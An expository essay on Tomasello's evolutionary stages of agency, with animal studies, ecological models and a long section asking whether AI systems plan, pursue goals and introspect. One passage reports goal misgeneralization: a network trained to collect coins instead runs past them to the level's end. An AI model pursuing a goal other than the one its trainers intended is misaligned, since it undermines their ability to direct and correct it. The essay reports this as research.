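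Monitoring tasks usually also require some restraint, so an impulsive animal could look unreflective. Comparing two conditions helps separate impulsiveness from a lack of reflection. Suppose one chimpanzee switches boxes on 70 per cent of trials after seeing the stone and 30 per cent after seeing the leaf. Another tends to stick with whatever it grabbed first, and switches on 45 per cent after the stone and 5 per cent after the leaf. The difference is 40 percentage points for both, so they are equally sensitive to the evidence even though the second is much more impulsive.

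Suppose 40 animals take both tests, and 12 pass the monitoring test and 20 pass the restraint test. About six of the 12 should fail the restraint test if the abilities are unrelated, and none should if monitoring depends on restraint. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance that none of the 12 would fail is less than one in a thousand. A single exception wouldn't refute Tomasello, however, because if the restraint test wrongly fails one capable animal in ten, about one of the 12 would probably look like an exception.

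Finding no exceptions wouldn't prove that monitoring depends on restraint either, because the restraint test might simply be easier. Nearly every pupil who passes a hard history exam will pass an easy geography exam, but nobody needs geography to do history. A stronger test would interfere with restraint directly, perhaps by making the animals hungrier, and measure whether their responses to stone and leaf differ less. If an animal that was now grabbing at everything still responded differently to the two, its monitoring could not depend on restraint at that moment. If the difference disappeared, that would support Tomasello's order, provided that hunger hadn't made the animal stop paying attention.

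## Did unpredictable surroundings drive the changes?

Each extra tier of control needs brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and usually a longer childhood in which to develop. Tomasello told Carroll that chimpanzee mothers in the wild often have two youngsters clinging to them, which makes it harder to escape from a leopard. Abilities with such drawbacks can evolve only if they also bring large benefits. Tomasello thinks that at every stage the benefit was a better way of dealing with the unexpected. For example, watering holes differ from place to place and change, so an animal can't inherit the location of the one near its birthplace, only the means to find one.

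In a passage that Kling quotes, Tomasello links the four kinds of agent to four kinds of uncertainty, "created mainly by four different types of social interaction". He considers other creatures the main source of uncertainty. This is plausible because other creatures respond to what an animal does. Prey dodge and rivals get to the food first, while the weather can be unpredictable but doesn't react to the animal. On Tomasello's account, this led to a kind of arms race. Animals that pursue goals flexibly are harder for others to predict, so the others benefit from better control too.

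### Four problems

Goal-directed agents such as lizards have to cope with quick, erratic prey and predators, as emptywheel explains. Some prey zigzag at random when chased. A hunter gains more against such prey from correcting its course quickly than from planning, which fits Tomasello's view that simple feedback control came first.

According to Spinuzzi, Tomasello proposes that social competition favoured planning before acting in early mammals. This is the least convincing of his four hypotheses. Many small mammals live mostly alone, and nobody knows how social the first mammals were. Lizards also compete with their own kind (male anoles defend territories), so competition alone can't explain why mammals acquired an executive tier and lizards didn't. In Kling's reading, this tier evolved because animals were uncertain which path to food would succeed. That explanation doesn't require animals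 to live in groups, but lizards also have to find their way round obstacles.

The hypothesis about apes concerns competition for fruit. Emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023) explains that fruit trees grow in small clumps and ripen at different times, so chimpanzees split into small parties to search for them. When a party finds fruit, its dominant member takes all it wants. A subordinate is more likely to get enough if it can predict what the others will do.

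Chimpanzees can make some of these predictions. In an experiment that Emptywheel describes, they learned from their own experience which lids they could see through. They then competed with a person for food in two boxes, and he took the food away if he saw them reaching for it. The chimpanzees used what they had learned to work out which box he couldn't see into. The experiment shows that this ability can help in competition, but not that it evolved for that purpose.

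Tomasello's explanation also depends on the common ancestor of the great apes having lived somewhat like a chimpanzee. But gorillas eat a lot of leaves and travel in fairly stable groups, and adult orangutans forage mostly alone. If all great apes are rational agents, competition within small fruit-eating parties may explain only why chimpanzees have kept rational agency, not why it first evolved.

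In *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026) propose a chain of causes for the changes in humans. Changes in climate may have helped ground-living monkeys to spread, which then competed with early humans for food that individuals could gather alone. Early humans therefore turned to large animals, which they could hunt or scavenge only in groups. In emptywheel's description of scavenging, some might have kept rival species away from a carcass while others gathered the meat. Foraging in groups worked so well that human groups grew, multiplied and began to compete with one another. From about 130,000 years ago, that competition favoured groups whose members were loyal and well coordinated.

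Needing a partner would also have made generosity worthwhile. Tomasello told Carroll that the biologist Gilbert Roberts has a rule for this with the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. Helping pays when

sB > K

where B is the benefit to the partner, K is the cost to the helper, and s measures how much the helper depends on the partner. If s is 0.3, bringing a sick hunting partner food worth 10 units to him pays as long as it costs the helper less than 3. The rule explains why selection might favour looking after partners, but not why people came to feel that they owed it to them.

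Li and colleagues date this transition, the start of collaborative foraging, to about 2 million years ago, more than a million years earlier than the date Tomasello gave Carroll and well before *Homo heidelbergensis*. The earlier date changes which climates and competitors could have caused it.

Foraging may not have been the only pressure. Planer's *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* examines a 2017 model by Tomasello and Ivan González-Cabrera that combines collaborative foraging with cooperative breeding, in which others help a mother raise her young. The two pressures could easily have acted together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

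### When flexibility pays

Tomasello's hypothesis resembles the environmental complexity thesis, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defended in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). The thesis holds that the function of cognition is to help an animal deal with environmental complexity, meaning the variety of states the environment can be in. This variety can come from anything, including the weather, whereas Tomasello emphasises other animals. Godfrey-Smith also pointed out that variety doesn't always favour flexibility, because a flexible animal can respond to a misleading cue.

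A simple model shows why. Suppose that an animal can inherit a fixed action, which succeeds with probability f. Alternatively, it can follow a cue that points to the right action with probability r. Following the cue has a cost, c, which covers the extra brain tissue and the time spent looking, on the same scale as success. Flexibility pays when

r − c > f

The figures below are only illustrative.

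| Surroundings | Fixed action succeeds (f) | Cue is right (r) | Cost (c) | Flexible agent's net score (r − c) | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, with a good cue | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Flexible |
| Stable, with the same cue | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Fixed |
| Variable, with a poor cue | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Fixed |

The fixed action fails equally often in the two variable environments, but flexibility helps in only one of them. With the poor cue, the flexible animal would do worse even if looking took no time or energy. Unpredictable surroundings therefore favour flexibility only if they contain something the animal can use to predict what will work.

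The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for an animal with predators. Suppose (again for illustration) that a predator is nearby 5 per cent of the time, and that an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing for no reason and 100 by failing to flee from a predator. An animal that never flees loses 5 units on average, while one that always flees loses 0.95. If the animal instead follows a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a predator, it loses 0.5 from the predators it misses and 0.095 from false alarms, or about 0.6. Watching for predators is then worthwhile if the watching itself uses up less than about 0.35 units, even though staying put would be the right choice 95 per cent of the time. Rare but deadly predators could therefore have favoured goal-directed attention in early vertebrates.

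The behavioural ecologist David Stephens, in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), distinguished change between generations from change within a lifetime. The first lowers f, because what worked for the parents may fail for their young, while the second lowers r, because what an animal learned yesterday may be wrong today. Learning should therefore evolve where conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay much the same during an individual's life. Tomasello's watering hole meets both conditions. If the water moved every day and left no sign of where it had gone, an animal would gain nothing by learning where it was.

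Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference* (2009). In each generation, the flies encountered two flavours of jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then laid their eggs on fresh jelly of both flavours, without quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from the eggs on only one flavour. In some populations this was usually the flavour that had not been bitter, which made experience a more reliable guide than it was in others. The researchers separately varied how consistently they bred from the same flavour across generations.

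After dozens of generations, the flies had become better learners where experience was reliable and the best flavour kept changing. Where experience was unreliable, changes in the best flavour did not favour learning. Where one flavour was nearly always best, an unlearned preference was enough. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review covering inborn biases in learning, describes later work in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a bitter taste with colours or odours. Their results supported the idea that associations that were reliable in a species' past affect what it learns easily.

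Dunlap and Stephens set the conditions themselves and then watched learning evolve, so their results are better evidence about causes than comparisons between living species are. The experiment supports the general logic of Tomasello's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that uncertainty produces new tiers of control, because a fly that learns to avoid a flavour isn't comparing plans or checking its own reasons.

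The same logic applies to rivals. An animal that doesn't know what its rivals want has few good cues to what they will do. If it can work out what they want and what they can see, it can predict their behaviour much better, which raises r. Competition could therefore favour the ability to understand others. However, rivals also benefit from being hard to read, which lowers r again, so an arms race need not keep favouring more control.

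### Hiding from a predator

The layout of a habitat can also affect whether planning is worthwhile. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used computer simulations of encounters between predators and prey to compare prey that planned by trying out possible moves internally with prey that relied on habit. Planning brought a significant advantage on land but not in water, where animals can't see nearly as far. The advantage was greatest in savanna-like habitats, where open ground alternates with clusters of vegetation.

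On open ground, prey can see a predator from far away but have nowhere to hide. Dense cover hides them but blocks too much of their view for them to plan around the predator. A patchy habitat lets them see far enough to plan and gives them a choice of routes, some of them hidden from the predator. It therefore has both the variety and the reliable cues that the simple model requires.

These results fit only part of Tomasello's account. They support the idea that predation can favour animals that imagine their moves before making them, but they don't explain why this ability would have evolved in mammals rather than lizards. Many lizards hunt by sight on land among scattered rocks and plants, so they should have had as much reason to plan as any mammal. The early mammals were probably active mainly at night, when they couldn't see far. They may have used smell and hearing to plan instead.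 Alternatively, mammals may have had more energy to spare for larger brains, since warm-blooded animals eat far more than lizards.

### Brains, climates and diets

If unpredictable surroundings favour flexible control, species from changeable places should have more of it. Researchers usually test this by comparing brain size relative to body size, because they can measure both in thousands of species. In *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 releases of birds into new regions. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to be the species that invent new ways of feeding, which suggests that their flexibility helped them.

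Large-brained birds cope well with new surroundings, but that does not show that such surroundings made their brains larger. In *Big Brains Stabilize Populations and Facilitate Colonization of Variable Habitats in Birds* (2017), Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found that when conditions varied, populations of large-brained birds were steadier than those of smaller-brained birds. But they also reconstructed the birds' family tree and found that large brains had often evolved before a lineage moved into variable habitats. In those lineages, large brains helped the birds to live in variable habitats, but the habitats could not have been the original reason the brains evolved.

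Tomasello himself gives an example of behaviour changing before anatomy. He asked Carroll to imagine lizards whose insect prey disappears from the ground and remains only in trees. The lizards that climb after it survive, and natural selection then favours longer claws. By the same reasoning, animals that are already flexible may move into unpredictable places because they can cope there. That would produce the correlation his hypothesis predicts, but with cause and effect reversed.

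Animals can also survive in a variable climate without large brains. Fristoe and Botero (2019) found in *Alternative Ecological Strategies Lead to Avian Brain Size Bimodality in Variable Habitats* that places with harsh, unpredictable winters have many birds with large brains but also many with small ones. The small-brained species tend to have large bodies, eat food that is plentiful but hard to digest, and reproduce quickly. These birds have a fixed strategy that works often enough, which in the simple model means a high f.

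Seasonal habitats seem to favour both larger and smaller brains in primates. Janneke van Woerden and colleagues (2012) studied monkeys and apes from Africa and Asia in *Large Brains Buffer Energetic Effects of Seasonal Habitats in Catarrhine Primates*. Species whose energy intake varied more over the year had smaller brains, presumably because a large brain is difficult to feed through a lean season. But large-brained species also kept their intake steadier than the changes in their habitat would suggest, perhaps by switching foods. Van Woerden's earlier work on lemurs and their relatives had found the first pattern but no clear evidence of the second. A changeable environment can therefore make flexible behaviour more useful while making the large brain that supports it harder to feed.

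Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) compared more than 140 species in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality*. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25 per cent larger than leaf-eaters of the same body size, but species in larger groups did not have larger brains. (Diet also predicted self-restraint better than group size did.) This fits the part of Tomasello's hypothesis about scattered fruit better than the part about rivals. But fruit provides more energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters may have larger brains just because they have more energy to sustain them. Group size is also a poor measure of competition, because a large troop eating leaves may have less to fight over than three chimpanzees in a fig tree.

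Even these correlations are fragile. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Link between Brain Size and Behavioural Ecology in Primates*, repeated such analyses with two large datasets. They too found little effect of group size, but other results depended on which dataset they used, even when the species and ecological measures were the same. They doubted that researchers can infer much about cognition from correlates of brain size.

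Brain size is a weak stand-in for agency. A brain also processes sights and smells and controls the body, and ravens, with much smaller brains, match chimpanzees on the cylinder test. Tests of behaviour would be more informative. In *Fission-Fusion Dynamics, Behavioral Flexibility, and Inhibitory Control in Primates* (2008), Federica Amici, Filippo Aureli and Josep Call gave seven primate species five tests of restraint. The best performers were chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and spider monkeys, all of which split up and regroup often. Gorillas, capuchins and long-tailed macaques, which live in more stable groups, did worse.

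Spider monkeys are only distantly related to apes, but they also eat scattered fruit and forage in changing parties. Their restraint scores suggest that this way of life affects restraint more than being an ape does. This supports Tomasello's ecological hypothesis but not his boundary between apes and monkeys. However, with only seven species, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Restraint also belongs to his second stage, not his third.

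### Steps that happened once

Comparing more species can't completely solve the problem, because each transition on the human line happened only once. When early humans began to forage together, the climate was changing, ground-living monkeys were spreading, and people were making stone tools and growing larger brains. Any of these could have helped cause joint agency or resulted from it. The ancestors of baboons lived through many of the same changes in Africa without becoming joint agents in Tomasello's sense. The need to hunt together isn't enough either, since many other animals hunt cooperatively, as Downes and colleagues point out. Tomasello can answer that only apes already had the abilities that joint agency builds on. That is reasonable, but it means the surroundings explain at most the timing of the change.

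The closest we can come to repeating these events is to study lineages that faced similar problems independently. Spider monkeys would be good subjects for the experiment in which chimpanzees heard a box rattle and then saw a stone or a leaf come out of it. If spider monkeys also changed their minds more often after seeing the stone than the leaf, and related monkeys that eat more leaves and live in more stable groups did not, it would be much more plausible that competition for scattered fruit favours the abilities Tomasello calls rational.

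## Do trained AI systems pursue goals and weigh options?

Some AI systems now behave flexibly enough to raise the question of whether they are goal-directed or intentional agents, the first two stages in Tomasello's account, even though they have no evolutionary history of hunting prey or competing for fruit. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello suggests that engineers who want human-like AI could learn from the order in which biological agents evolved. Language models depart from that order because their training starts with language, which evolved last.

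Tomasello had already considered machines in his 2022 book. According to *evolution of agency m tomasello*, a set of online notes on the book, he grants that machines made of nonliving parts can act in many ways like agents. He also observes that engineers who want a machine to cope with the unexpected nearly always use feedback control. He thinks living agents differ most clearly from machines "as they are currently configured" in flexibly attending to situations relevant to their goals. He was judging the machines of the time, and newer ones may be different.

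### Three kinds of system

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it for a cake recipe, it writes one and stops, with no feedback on how the cake turned out. The same model can also work in a loop, in which a program called a runtime passes its output to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns the results to the model as new text. Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it act and strengthening whatever behavior led to reward. Developers now train many language models partly in this way, but the clearest examples are networks that play games, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

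| Part of the feedback loop | Language model writing one reply | Language model fixing a program with tools | Network trained to play Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's request | The user's request | Not stated anywhere; training rewarded boxes on targets |
| What it senses | The request and its own text so far | Error messages and test results | The board after each move |
| What it does | Adds the next piece of text | Edits files and runs programs | Moves and pushes boxes |
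| What its actions change | Only the text | The program it is fixing | The board |

A model writing one reply can correct its own arithmetic halfway through, because it reads what it has written. But it gets no information about the world outside the text, so it does not meet Tomasello's requirements for a goal-directed agent. A model with tools comes much closer. It runs the tests, reads the error, changes the code and runs the tests again, just as Miller, Galanter and Pribram's carpenter keeps checking the nail. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes users who delegate a goal to such a system, which then works until it has reached the goal, is blocked or unsafe, would exceed its authority, or has no good reason to continue. The paper doesn't consider this persistence enough for agency in its stronger sense, though it goes well beyond what a thermostat can do.

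Tool-using models also seem to attend to relevant situations, since what they look at changes with the goal even when the scene stays the same. A coding agent will open different files to repair a program's login page than to speed up the same program's search. Tomasello could reply that a lizard stops eating when it sees a python it wasn't looking for, whereas a coding agent sees little except the results of its own requests. That difference is real, but it depends on what the runtime shows the model, which engineers can change.

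*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a deeper difference between brains and agents built on language models. A brain makes predictions within layers of feedback control that have been tuned by the consequences of its actions. An agent built on a language model combines a learned core with an engineered runtime, which handles some of the control. For example, a text file may hold the list of finished steps, and ordinary code may determine when the agent stops. If only the core counts as the agent, it lacks a complete feedback loop. But Tomasello defines agency by how behaviour is organised, so he has no obvious reason to deny that the core and runtime together are an agent.

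### Unwilling or unable?

A model that fails a task may not be pursuing the goal, or may just not be good enough to reach it. Animal psychologists have the same problem with lizards that walk into transparent tubes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tries to solve it by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. The researchers tested each ability on its own, worked out how well a model with those abilities could do on a larger task, and compared this with its actual result. In simplified form, the score is

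G = (A − R) / (C − R)

where A is the actual result, R is what random behaviour would achieve, and C is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose random behaviour earns 20 points, the model's abilities should earn it 80, and it earns 65. Then G is 45/60, or 0.75.

One task was to estimate the heights of blocks from imprecise measurements. If a model was able to average several measurements but stopped after one, it lost points for lack of effort rather than lack of skill. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed on this measure. Telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

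The measure works only if the separate tests cover every ability that matters. Keeping a goal in mind while doing several other things may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it could be mistaken for one that is unwilling to pursue the goal. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Another difficulty is that almost any behaviour can be made to fit some goal. A stone, for example, could be said to have the goal of lying still. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) therefore consider whether a system's behaviour would be nearly optimal for many sparse goals, meaning goals that give reward in only a few situations. This makes it harder to invent a goal afterwards that rewards each movement the system made. But they tested their definition only in toy environments.

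*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a more direct test, in which an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way through grids that the researchers then altered. The model coped with changes that made a grid no harder, and with intermediate goals comparable to fetching a key to open a door. But it was sensitive to irrelevant features that looked like goals. This partly supports Tomasello's remark about attention, although a small model's weakness may not extend to larger ones, and animals are distractible too.

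*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Levin and Resnik also hold that whether a system is goal-directed depends on the observer. This objection is strong against scores based on behaviour alone, because the researcher chooses which goal to compare the behaviour with. It is weaker when an experimenter can find a plan inside a network, change it, and predict what the network will do next.

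### How long can a system keep at it?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

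In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

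These horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model runs. They also measure success, which Everitt and his colleagues distinguished from goal-directedness. Still, long tasks are hard to complete without correcting mistakes. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that causes failure unless it is corrected. A system that corrects none of these errors will finish about 5 per cent of the time, while one that corrects nine out of ten will finish about 74 per cent of the time. A system could also improve by making fewer errors, so a long horizon is only indirect evidence of good feedback control.

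### Plans inside the networks

A network's written reasoning does not settle whether it simulates and compares actions as an intentional agent does, because the text may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can instead look inside the network, and they can intervene there much more precisely than in a rat's hippocampus.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it" and looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Without intervention, the model ended that line in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they also added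 a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", although it no longer rhymed.

The changes affected the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the model had been writing towards an ending it had already represented. A model that only picked the most likely next word, without regard to what follows, would not have behaved like this. It is less clear that the model weighed its options. One of its two candidates could have prevailed simply because it was more active, just as a rat might turn towards whichever path its stronger habit favours.

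This evidence comes from a model writing a single reply. Such a model can therefore represent a future action, which is part of what Tomasello requires at his second stage, without the feedback from the world that he requires at his first. No animal described so far has that combination. It shows that planning ahead and acting on feedback are separable, but it doesn't count against his account of evolution, because the model learned from text written by people who could do both.

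The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. One careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner for good, so it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. From the network's activity, they could read which way it would later step onto each square and which way it would push a box off that square. The network formed these plans over several rounds of internal processing, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

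Bush and his colleagues then built levels with a short route and a longer one. They weakened the network's internal plan for the short route and inserted the start of a plan for the long route. The network usually completed the longer plan and followed it. A similar experiment in rats would settle whether they use their hippocampal sweeps to choose, but nobody has managed to do it.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reported in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* that their network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra rounds of processing before it pushed a box. This closely resembles a rat hesitating at a junction, and in the network the extra processing is known to improve the plan.

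Neither Sokoban study shows two complete plans with a value attached to each. The chess and Go program AlphaZero clearly compares options, since it plays out possible moves on an internal board and scores the resulting positions. Chai and Railton emphasise that it learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, without human games to copy. But its programmers wrote the search procedure, and it can only play board games. AlphaZero also has no impulses to inhibit while it searches. Inhibition may not be a necessary part of choosing, and animals may need it because their impulses evolved before their ability to plan.

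### Whose goal is it?

A common objection is that AI systems only pursue goals that people give them. Chai and Railton write that people mostly set the final goals of today's systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and plans. For instance, a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the car works out the route. Some critics therefore call such systems tools that carry out our tasks and have none of their own.

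Tomasello can't exclude machines just because their goals came from training. According to the notes on his book, he holds that nature ultimately built in animals' goals, so a lizard, for example, didn't choose to want crickets. If natural selection can give a lizard a goal without making it any less of an agent, it is hard to see why training couldn't do the same for a machine.

Training doesn't always produce the goal that the trainers had in mind, either. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end. Its behaviour fits a goal of reaching the end better than the goal of collecting coins. (It also fits a habit of moving right and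 jumping over whatever is in the way, and only something like the devaluation test used on rats could separate the two.)

A goal supplied by a user differs because it can change from one minute to the next. An employee's tasks also come from someone else, but she does them for her own reasons, such as her salary, and she can resign. Chai and Railton point out that people and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which helps them when circumstances change. Language models can choose goals when a task leaves them open, though *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) found that they don't choose as people do. Choosing one's own goals affects how independent an agent is, but Tomasello's first two stages concern how an individual pursues a goal, so a squirrel that never reconsiders its goal of finding nuts still qualifies for both.

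### Does an agent need a body?

Some objections from 2024 concerned systems with little memory and few ways to act. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) proposed a threshold at which an agent's history, its adaptable repertoire of actions and its environment all influence its behavior and goals, and judged that the language models of the time did not meet it. Systems with tools now keep records of earlier work, write new programs when they need them, and respond to what happens. But the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so what it learns during that work lasts only as long as its notes.

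Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, objects that language models have no senses and have not made decisions that affect the real world. The claim about decisions is too strong for AI in general, since Chai and Railton list systems that drive vehicles and make financial trades, and a language model that changes working software also affects the world. The claim about senses is true of a model that only reads text. Such a model can get information about its surroundings from error messages and test results, but far less than a lizard gets from its eyes.

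An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, objects on more practical grounds that engineers can't produce robust goal-directed behaviour just by combining modules for perception, planning and action. Its example is that nobody could yet trust such an agent to submit a grant proposal through a government website. Examples like this date quickly, but the general point has held up better, because success on well-defined software tasks doesn't guarantee success where the goal is vague and nothing signals an error.

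Other critics argue that, even with tools, a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself or set its own norms, whereas a living thing must keep itself alive. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, considers a sense of embodiment necessary for agency, but allows that some AI models may be low-level agents.

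This objection is right that language models don't maintain themselves, but that doesn't mean they can't pursue goals in Tomasello's sense. *The Embodied Hijack* emphasizes biological self-maintenance and says that language models have none, yet it grants them goal-directed problem-solving. A system could also maintain itself without being any better at solving problems. Chai and Railton's example of a simple agent is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. If it also returned to its charger whenever its battery ran low, it would maintain itself in a way that no coding agent does, but it would still have only a few fixed responses and be no better at finding another way when the usual one failed.

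## Do trained AI systems reflect and hold themselves to norms?

A coding agent that repairs a program after a failed test is correcting its work. Tomasello's rational agents also check the reasons for their decisions, and his socially normative agents hold themselves to standards they share with others. Language models talk fluently about doing both, but this is much weaker evidence that they do so than comparable behaviour would be in an animal.

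Unlike a chimpanzee that switches boxes after seeing a stone come out of the first one, a language model has learned from countless passages in which people doubt themselves, admit mistakes, make promises and tell each other off. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models can learn from such text how to act like introspective agents, whether or not they are. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the stronger view that their apparent self-monitoring is only a by-product of copying human patterns.

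But a model that learned from human text how to apologise and correct others isn't necessarily just imitating people. Children also learn this from adults, and we don't conclude that they never mean it. Researchers therefore need questions that a model can't answer from human text alone, such as whether it will get a particular problem right or whether someone has just tampered with its internal activity.

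### Does a model know what it knows?

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and says it is 70 per cent sure of every answer. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, which researchers call good calibration, but gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Another model says it is 95 per cent sure of each right answer and 90 per cent sure of each wrong one. It is overconfident, yet its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. One measure of this ability, known as metacognitive sensitivity, is

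S = P(c₁ > c₂) + ½P(c₁ = c₂)

where c₁ is the model's confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and c₂ its confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always says 70 per cent scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the overconfident one scores 1. Checking a particular decision requires sensitivity, because good calibration on average doesn't tell a model when to think again. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that sensitivity also depends on how good a model is at the task itself, so a more skilful model can look more self-aware than it is.

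According to the review of earlier work in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), large models are reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but their stated confidence tends to be too high and a poor guide to individual answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy until researchers trained models to predict accuracy. After training, confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it instead tracked consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked again. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

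Consistency is still a fact about the model, so tracking it is a form of self-monitoring. Hampton's monkeys did something similar when they declined a test after forgetting the picture, which they could do without considering why an answer might be wrong. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the approach of such animal experiments, testing whether models could use their confidence to make good choices rather than asking them to describe their confidence. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of this ability, though it was limited. One study in the *Metacognition in LLMs* survey found that long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made it harder for them to judge those answers.

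### Missing one's own mistakes

A reflective agent should also notice when its reasoning has gone wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by putting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often corrected the user's error but carried on from their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models. Roughly, a model that could correct 100 errors made by someone else would correct only 35 of them in its own text. The blind spot was 41.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

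Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The models could therefore find the mistakes but usually didn't check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* links this to training data with few examples of people correcting themselves. That seems plausible, since published writing mostly leaves out false starts. Newer models that have learned to reason at length often write "wait" unprompted, so these figures may not apply to them.

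For Tomasello's purposes, it matters what triggers the check. If a model reconsiders only when someone adds a word, that person is doing part of the monitoring. A model that has learned to write "wait" at regular intervals would be checking by habit. The best sign of a reflective tier would be that a model checks more often when its reasons are weak.

### Can a model report on its own insides?

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by changing a model's internal activity. He recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in the model and subtracted the activity that a neutral comparison produced. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt did not reveal whether he had injected anything, so the model could not infer the answer from the text. With the best settings, Claude Opus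 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When he asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seemed to be consulting what it had represented before the word appeared, which is closer to checking an intention than to describing a typical AI model.

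Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. He also sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection: the report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, this dependence must not go through the model's own earlier text, and the model must represent the state as its own. His experiments don't directly show that the last condition is met.

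Later work suggests that models detect less than their answers imply. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models. At the most favourable point in the network, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials, and it never did so in 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials, and 74.8 per cent of its wrong answers were "apple". It evidently detected that something was odd and then made up what it was. Injections also led the model to make other strange claims. At one setting, it reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

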